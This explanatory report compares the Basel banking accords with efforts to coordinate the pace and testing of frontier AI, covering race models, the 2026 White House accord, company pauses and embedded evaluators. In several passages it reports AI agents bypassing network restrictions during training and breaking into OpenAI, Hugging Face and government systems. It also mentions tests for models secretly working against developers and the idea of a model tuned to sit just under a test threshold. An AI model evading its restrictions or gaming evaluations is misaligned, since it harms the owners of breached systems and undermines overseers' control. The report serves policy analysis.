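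*Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) finds that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32%, while shareholders of other banks saw no significant change. This suggests that investors did not expect the accord to hurt Japanese banks. Share prices reflect only what investors expected, and investors may have been pleased that Japan had won its concession. But Scott and Iwahara (1995), in *In Search of a Level Playing Field*, also conclude that the accord did little to even out competition between American and Japanese banks. The two countries still had different tax and accounting rules, and different policies on protecting banks in trouble.

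Some people in Japan also wanted a stricter rule. Tamura shows that the Ministry of Finance had been trying to get Japanese banks to hold more capital and used the negotiations to press them. Officials warned the banks privately that the final terms might be severe, and the banks raised about 10 trillion yen from investors in 1987–89. But their assets grew just as fast, so the new money barely improved their protection against losses.

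Oatley and Nabors probably have the better explanation of why the Americans sought international rules. Their claim that only American banks gained is harder to accept, given how the share prices moved and what the Japanese ministry wanted.

### How banks passed the test and took more risk

The accord gave almost every company loan the same weight. A bank needed $8 of capital to lend $100, whether the borrower was one of the world's safest companies or a start-up deep in debt. Oatley argues that this gave banks a reason to prefer the start-up, because it paid more interest.

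Banks could also sell their safest loans. Suppose half of a bank's $100 of loans are safe, with expected losses of 0.2% a year, and half are risky, with expected losses of 4%. The bank expects to lose $2.10 a year. If it packages the safe half into securities, sells them to investors and lends the proceeds to other risky borrowers, it expects to lose $4 a year, but its capital ratio is still 8%. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used to get around the capital rules amounted to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

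Banks could also get around the rule by using promises to lend. The 1987 proposal had treated a tenth of any promise lasting up to a year as a loan. The 1988 accord counted none of such a promise, but half of a longer one. A bank needed $4 of capital to promise a company a $100 loan at any time in the next 366 days, but none if the promise lasted 364 days. So banks wrote many 364-day promises and renewed them.

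The concession to Japan tied its banks' capital to the stock market. A bank that had paid $10 for shares now worth $30 could count 45% of the $20 gain, or $9, as capital. If the share price halved to $15, the gain would shrink to $5 and the bank could count only $2.25. Tokyo share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, as the deadline for meeting the 8% capital requirement approached.

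The Japanese government responded by applying the rule leniently. According to Tamura, finance officials had an incentive to hide the scale of bad loans, because admitting it would have invited politicians to intervene. Politicians also preferred looser rules when a recession hit small businesses and builders that relied on bank credit. If the bank in the opening example hid its $5 loss, it would report a ratio of 8% when the true figure was about 3%. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) describes a 1998 land revaluation law that increased the capital Japanese banks could report.

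### Later accords and the crisis of 2008

The Basel Committee kept revising the rule to cover risks that earlier versions had missed. In 1996 it required banks to hold capital against losses from changes in market prices. The second accord, Basel II, which Lall (2014) dates to negotiations between 1999 and 2004, distinguished better between strong and weak borrowers. It used ratings from outside agencies or, for banks with approved systems, the bank's own estimates of risk. That reduced the incentive to lend to the start-up, but it gave banks using their own estimates a reason to underestimate risk, since a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

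Each revision also reopened the argument over whose banks the rules would put at a disadvantage. Oatley reports that Germany delayed publication of the Basel II proposals to protect advantages its banks had under the first accord. European governments also complained that relying on banks' own risk ratings would favour American banks, which used them more.

Many of the banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 had reported capital above the minimum. Some had moved mortgage securities into separate companies and promised those companies short-term credit, so the banks had to support them when investors stopped lending. European banks had begun to use Basel II while the largest American commercial banks still reported under the 1988 accord, but these uneven rules were only part of the problem. The crisis also spread because banks had taken on too much short-term debt, which the capital ratio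 did not measure.

The committee responded with Basel III, which it negotiated in 2009–11 and completed in 2017–19. One of the later additions, the output floor, limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk estimates. Once the floor applies in full, a bank must count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. If the standard method gives $100 and the bank's own model gives $50, the bank must use $72.50. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs $5.80 of capital instead of $4.

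The final Basel III rules were due to start on 1 January 2023. In October 2025 the Basel Committee announced that the output floor and the revised rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* finds that only about a third of the 28 jurisdictions had fully implemented all eight revised standards. Seven had yet to draft rules for at least one standard.

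The United States, which had pushed for the first accord, was still rewriting its version of the rules in 2026. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes proposals that American regulators issued on 19 March, with US-specific adjustments, and notes growing differences from the British and European rules. So even in the countries that negotiate the standard, banks that report the same ratio may not be equally safe.

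### An AI threshold spread through market access

Governments could spread an evaluation threshold in much the same way. If the United States and the European Union required every AI model sold there to pass an agreed test, foreign developers would have to pass it or give up those customers. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell there. But a military project, or a company that serves only its home market, doesn't need foreign customers the way Japanese banks needed London. Restricting market access therefore won't be enough if the threshold is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

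Developers would also adapt to the test, as banks did to the ratio. In the earlier example, two developers agreed to withhold any model that could break into half of a set of simulated computer networks until experts approved its safeguards. A developer could train its model to stay at 49%, as banks wrote promises for 364 days. It could also release a model that scored well below half but was dangerous in a way the test did not cover, such as helping to design a weapon.

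Even a good test can give different results if supervisors run it differently. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into each network on any one attempt. A supervisor who allows one attempt will measure a success rate of about 20%, while one who allows ten independent attempts will measure about 89%, and only the second would withhold the model. The two supervisors would have to agree on the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model could use, and each would need a way to check that the other complied.

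They would also have to change the test as models improved, probably much faster than the Basel Committee changed its rules. Oatley thinks international negotiation is too slow for banking and proposes that countries agree on broad aims, write their own rules and let an international body review them. For AI, this would let each government replace an outdated test quickly, but it would also bring back differences between national rules, and with them the complaint that American banks made in 1986.

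## Slowing development among competing AI companies

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that the industry was improving its systems too fast and that none of their companies could slow down alone. American banks had made a similar complaint forty years earlier, when they warned that foreign rivals would undercut them if they alone had to hold more capital.

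### A letter, an essay and an accord

Employees had made the case first, in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier," which asked for tools to slow AI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of two companies that share a danger, reports that more than 1,300 people signed the letter. But it didn't commit the signatories' employers, so every company remained free to carry on as before.

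In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) lists its three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Anthropic committed to the first step, as did Sam Altman on behalf of OpenAI, but none of the four companies promised to slow down.

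On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four duties for each company:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems
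- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord also sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI.

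The companies agreed to their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met White House officials. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they would implement the internal controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by that date to review compliance.

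The five developers that Epoch AI ranks highest by compute all signed the accord, so nearly all the American companies that matter most have joined. But they gave up very little. Barrett's theory predicts this combination of broad participation and weak commitments when nobody can enforce anything stronger.

### Two companies and one shared danger

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. Their model has four parts:

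1. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for what people know how to control, rises at a fixed speed *g*. This is slower than full speed.
3. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it would end both companies' profits for good.
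4. A company's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's does.

Suppose the companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. They can both keep to the threshold from then on, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, or both race. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits and *λ* the rate of disaster above the threshold, and take *λ* as constant for simplicity. For each dollar of current profit, the two choices are worth:

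- pacing: 1 ÷ [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]
- racing: 1 ÷ [*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*]

Profits grow faster in a race, but the danger acts as an extra discount on all of them. Pacing is worth more than racing when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Below that level, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.

A second cutoff determines whether racing remains an equilibrium. Suppose one company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the threshold, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth in its own profit but avoids the danger *λ* until the rival catches up. When *λ* is larger than (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader does better by slowing down, so racing by both can't be an equilibrium.

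With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Danger *λ* | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

At a danger of 0.9, both companies would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh model a company that starts with a small lead and slows down until its rival, which keeps racing, has caught up. The company earns 0.3396 for each dollar of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, and this small loss is enough to make it refuse to slow down.

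Two companies can solve this problem by agreeing to pace for as long as both do so, and to race forever if either stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that this agreement works if the danger never exceeds the second cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to both companies as racing. Each would carry out the threat because racing is its best reply to a rival that races. But the model doesn't address Barrett's objection that the players may prefer to forgive a breach.

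Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. When the companies are already far above the threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so they keep racing. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before the danger has built up, although the danger is also hardest to see then.

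The companies in this model fear disaster only because it would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the companies also cared about losses to everyone else, they would pace in more cases.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see its rival's speed at every moment. In practice, companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay *L* between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed.

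A cheat can now race for a period *L* while its rival still paces. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that it never loses. With a constant danger, secretly racing is worth

(1 − *e*^(−*aL*)) ÷ *a* + *e*^(−*aL*) ÷ *b*

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The first term is the profit before discovery and the second is the profit afterwards. Pacing survives only if this total is no more than pacing is worth, which in the example is 0.40.

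At a danger of 0.9, companies can keep pacing if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 of the model's time units. Profits in an open race would grow by about 84% in that time if no disaster happened. At a danger of 0.6, the limit drops to about 0.09 units, in which those profits would grow by about 9%. Companies can't keep pacing with any delay when the danger is below the first cutoff, but they can with a delay of any length when it is above the second.

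This makes Amodei's first step more valuable than it seems. Placing outside evaluators in a company could shorten how long it can race unnoticed, as long as rivals learn what the evaluators find, even though it doesn't limit the company's speed. The accord's auditors may not help with this, because the companies don't have to publish the results.

Even a company's own engineers can miss what its AI systems are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions during training and tests between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

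### Why each company races harder when it has more rivals

Gan extends the problem to any number of companies. They race through a takeoff period, which begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

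Delay reduces the danger in this model because safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard. In the main version of the model, *V* is larger when companies are racing faster.

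The result depends on four quantities:

- *N* is the number of companies.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- *k* is how much a head start matters. Each month of it raises a company's odds of beating a given rival by about 7.5%.
- *p* is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the companies stand to gain. If each company is worth *B* without the prize, *p* = prize ÷ (prize + *NB*).

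Suppose one of *N* equal companies speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. It accounts for one *N*th of the industry's danger, so it adds *V*/*N* to the total hazard. In return it gets its money a month sooner, which is worth *r*. It also becomes more likely to win the prize. Its chance was 1/*N*, and a month's head start adds about *k*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Measured against what the company already expects to earn, that is worth *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. The company keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

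*V*/*N* = *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a company would need before it accepted another month of delay:

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

If one rule bound all the companies, they would finish together and one of them would still win the prize, so none could gain on a rival by hurrying. They would also count the whole danger instead of one *N*th of it, and their hurdle would be just *r*.

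Gan sets the prize at three times *B*. For three companies *p* is then 0.5, and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. The other cases follow in the same way:

| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
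| Four companies racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Having fewer competitors helps, but two companies without a common rule still take less than half as long as three with one. A 0.06% rule would be an almost complete halt, and governments might not accept such a long delay. If the rule could add no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. AI Futures Project's proposal would leave each company about 5% of its compute for capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit at that level gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

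The companies would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No company could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### One company, two companies or all three

Gan finds that if one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% limit alone, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from binding all three companies to the same limit. The share is similar for milder limits. A company that cuts its own research to 5% achieves 28% of what a common limit at that level would, and one that cuts to 10% achieves 30%.

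Gan concludes that a pledge on speed does little unless it binds every company, but reports no figures for an agreement between two of the three. Those figures can be calculated with the paper's payoff formula, which multiplies the chance of no catastrophe by a time discount and by the company's expected worth. The table assumes that a company without the prize is worth 1 and that the prize is worth 3. The row for two companies also assumes that the third stays at 50%.

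| Companies keeping to 0.06% | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 | 75% |
| One | 0.38 | 1.01 | 57% |
| Two | 0.54 | 2.24 | 39% |
| Three | 1.59 | – | 6% |

The stability test used for Barrett's ten actors also applies to these payoffs. A single company loses by holding back. Two companies gain a little by holding back together, and this pair is stable because if either left, the other would go back to racing and both would return to 0.48. All three together would do much better, but any one of them could raise its payoff from 1.59 to 2.24 by leaving, because the other two would still find it worthwhile to continue.

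So two companies could achieve about half of what the common rule would, which is more than Gan's conclusion suggests. But the third company would finish 51 months ahead of them and win the prize about 96% of the time. The pair's gain would also nearly disappear if the third company moved up to 95%, because each member would then get 0.48, almost exactly what it gets by racing. The third company might well slow down instead, since it would gain little from extending such a long lead, and then the pair would do better than the table shows.

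The others would need a penalty worth more than 0.65, or about two-thirds of a company's value without the prize, to bring the third company in. Companies have no obvious way to impose that on a competitor, and competition law may limit what they can agree to. The US government could impose the limit by law on all the leading American developers.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by AI Futures Project. The 50% research share for three companies is also an input, because Gan chose *k* to produce it. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether three real companies would race that hard, but if they did, we could use it to work out how another rival or a common rule would change their behaviour.

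Gan reruns the model under other assumptions, with these results for three companies:

| | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 75% | 6% |
| Danger of 25% at full speed | 25% | 4% |
| Takeoff period of 36 months at full speed | 75% | 4% |
| Prize share of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 49% | 6% |
| Safety research a quarter less productive | 89% | 7% |
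| Safety research half again as productive | 59% | 4% |

A common rule is much safer in every row, but the benefit varies widely. At the lower danger level, for example, it is 21 percentage points instead of 69. All these versions assume that safety researchers learn something useful during a delay. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down.

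The finding that companies race harder when there are more of them is less robust. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies. If each additional company instead adds danger, the paper's formula gives hurdles of about 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four companies, so a fourth company no longer makes the others race harder. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because a catastrophe could start at more companies.

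Leaving out customers is harder to defend. The companies in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, so four racing companies give all their compute to research and safety and stop selling anything. Real companies need the revenue. By one estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments of that size could limit research, because the company has to sell a lot of inference to pay for them. They could also pressure the company to move faster, because customers may leave for a better model.

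The same omission affects what Gan says about the accord. If its audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing companies in the model would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, again leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Companies with customers to serve probably couldn't offset the audits so completely, but the accord still doesn't change what a company gains by finishing first.

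The two papers also differ on whether companies would keep voluntary promises to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can keep such a promise, while in Gan's model, all three companies would break it. Much of the difference comes from timing. Gan's companies choose a research share once and never react to one another, so none can punish another for breaking its promise. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond. Neither paper shows whether three or more companies that could watch one another would keep their promises.

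### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had taken a two-week pause from the training that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

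OpenAI stopped again in September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for October.

Competitors kept releasing models around these dates. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before news of OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Meta, however, said in mid-September that it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

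Release dates are weak evidence of how much research a company is doing, because developers usually begin work on a model months before they release it. A company could have cut its research in August and still launched a finished model in September. The release dates therefore don't establish that this is Gan's case of one restrained company whose rivals carry on almost as before, despite the resemblance. The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in August doesn't show that either was responding to the other, because each had its own incidents to deal with.

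The pauses also differed from the restraint in the models. Each company stopped particular kinds of work until it had better safeguards, and neither pause depended on what competitors did. A few weeks is short compared with an 18-month takeoff period. The episodes show that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work without an agreement when it sees the danger as its own, but they leave open whether it would stay stopped for a year while competitors moved ahead.

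### Pooling two companies' compute

Two companies might also try to end a race by sharing their chips. Each would have less reason to hurry to keep up with the other, but together they could do more research than either could alone.

In Gan's model, research speed grows only with the square root of compute. If two equal companies pooled all their compute on a single project and kept half of it on capability research, they would work about 41% faster than either had before, and a takeoff period of 18 months would shrink to about 14. They would have to cut the research share to 25% to stay at 18 months, and cut it further to slow down.

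The square root may understate the gain from pooling, because two companies that work separately probably repeat many of the same experiments. Together they would need to run each only once. They could also test ideas at a larger scale. If each company could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, together they could do it in about 50, provided they could link their data centres without losing efficiency.

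Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. In that model, cooperation makes both companies' projects more valuable, so they are ready to deploy sooner and safety researchers have less time. The chance that a release is unsafe falls steadily with the time spent on safety. If it falls by about 5% a month, releasing after 14.4 months instead of 18 raises the chance from 41% to 49%.

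Kapelko proposes that a regulator arrange such deals, charge the companies for the extra damage expected from them, and spend the money on safety research. The scheme depends on that research not also making models more capable. Otherwise, each deal could speed up development more than it improves safety. The proposal is purely theoretical, and Kapelko assumes that companies rarely cooperate directly, because such deals are costly to negotiate and check.

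A full merger would remove a competitor, and in Gan's model two companies race less hard than three. The merger could therefore slow development even though the merged company would have more chips. Companies that pooled their chips but still competed to release the results would speed up their research and keep most of their rivalry.

To slow development, an agreement between two AI companies to pool compute for safety research would also have to limit capability research on all the other compute they own or rent. Otherwise, the companies could offset their contributions by cutting their own safety research. Suppose each company has 100 units of compute and spends 5 on safety research. Each then contributes 5 units to a joint pool reserved for safety research. Without breaking the agreement, each could close its own safety programme and move those 5 units to capability research. Safety research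 would still get 10 units in total.

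## Shared evaluation thresholds for AI models

Two AI companies need far less trust to test each other's models than to pool their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But a shared test doesn't slow developers down until they also agree on how to respond to a bad result, and that agreement is much harder to keep.

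### Why a common test is easier than a common response

Suppose two developers can each measure their models' hacking ability with test A or test B. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they use the same test, because they can then compare results, and 1 if they use different tests. In each cell below, the first number is the row developer's payoff and the second is the column developer's.

| | Test A | Test B |
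|---|---|---|
| **Test A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Test B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A developer's payoff falls from 3 to 1 if it alone abandons the common test, so neither developer needs a penalty to keep using it. They may still argue over which test to adopt, since each would like one that suits its own models.

Now suppose both have models that reach the trigger level, and each can hold its model back or release it:

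| | Hold back | Release |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Release** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Releasing earns a developer 4 instead of 3 if the other developer holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. Both are therefore tempted to release, and if both do, each gets 1. A penalty of more than 1 for releasing would remove the temptation in both cases.

A quick response might also deter a developer from breaking the agreement. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and the second developer releases its own model as soon as it learns that the first has broken the agreement. If that takes a fraction *f* of the year, the first developer earns 4*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 3*f*. That is more than 3 only if *f* is above two-thirds, so the second developer has eight months to find out and respond. In practice it would probably have less, because the calculation leaves out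 any lasting advantage the first developer gets from its head start.

The two agreements also affect each other. Developers that only publish their scores have little reason to fight over the test, but once a high score obliges them to withhold a product, they will want a test on which their models are unlikely to score high.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. An automated auditor built on Anthropic's Claude simulated users and situations. Another Claude model graded about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones to produce the misuse scores.

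GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at keeping a password secret but worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests for false statements.

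OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. They had not agreed on any score that would force either company to change or withdraw a model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it launched that August, was better at refusing harmful requests, but the company had been working on this before it saw Anthropic's results.

They had not adopted a common test either, since each used its own. OpenAI's results show why a common test might be hard to design. Some of its prompts came from people trying to break OpenAI's own models, and the testers reused them word for word on Claude. A model can look safer on such a test because nobody has searched for its particular weaknesses. If a score could block a release, each developer would want equally determined attackers to test its rival's models.

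Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes as another shortcoming that the companies tested only models they had already released. The tests therefore came too late to hold those models back.

### Tests by the American and British institutes

Governments had already tested models before release. In April 2024, the United States and Britain agreed that their AI safety institutes would develop tests together. Late that year, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on skills including biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best of the other models tested solved 35%.

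The institutes gave the developers their findings and published reports, but had no power to stop a release. The developers released both models. The two governments had settled much of the first problem, how to test, but had not tried to settle the second.

Other outsiders have had early access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving independent assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the practice to GPT-4 and lists deception, laboratory planning and hacking among the areas in which outsiders tested GPT-5.

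### Evaluators inside the companies

A test just before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do harm while only its developer is using it, and that the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. Apollo itself does such evaluations.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators access like an employee's, but they have carried out the promise quite differently. The table compares two nonprofit evaluators, METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI:

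| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and incidents | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception |
| Access | Six staff, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected records |
| Publication | No prior approval, limited redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
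| Result that compels action | None announced | None announced |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes Anthropic's terms for evaluator access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes OpenAI's. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, including those on models that nobody outside OpenAI can use.

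Some of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties.

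OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

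Critics doubt that this is what OpenAI promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge. OpenAI may still grant more, since it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

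Even frank reports may reach competitors late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that a company has broken an agreement, the delay leaves its rivals less time to respond.

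METR's first published review since the September pledges, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that evaluators with access can still disagree with a company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The evaluators agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when a model has reached it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings no weight in their decisions.

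### What the companies promised in Seoul and wrote afterwards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers committed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep it below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own results.

By March 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments, and METR counted 12 that had published a framework. In a statement on the follow-up summit in Paris, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but called on governments to enforce openness about the companies' plans and help measure the risks.

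The frameworks differ even on a single danger. This table compares what three developers wrote about hacking, using their 2025 terms except for Anthropic's competitor clause, which dates from February 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Specialist tests before or after release | Capability tests, reviewed by an internal safety group | Regular early-warning tests |
| Trigger | No fixed level | "High" if a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Enough help with major attacks to add severe harm |
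| Response | Consider limiting access or releasing in stages | For High, safeguards before release; for Critical, safeguards during development too | Security measures, and a safety review before release |
| If a competitor proceeds | Need not delay once it believes it has no significant lead | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Following the framework may depend on whether others do the same |

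The same model could therefore require safeguards at one company and only a discussion at another. None of the three competitor clauses requires an outsider to confirm what the competitor has done.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version replaced this well-known promise with a commitment to delay dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

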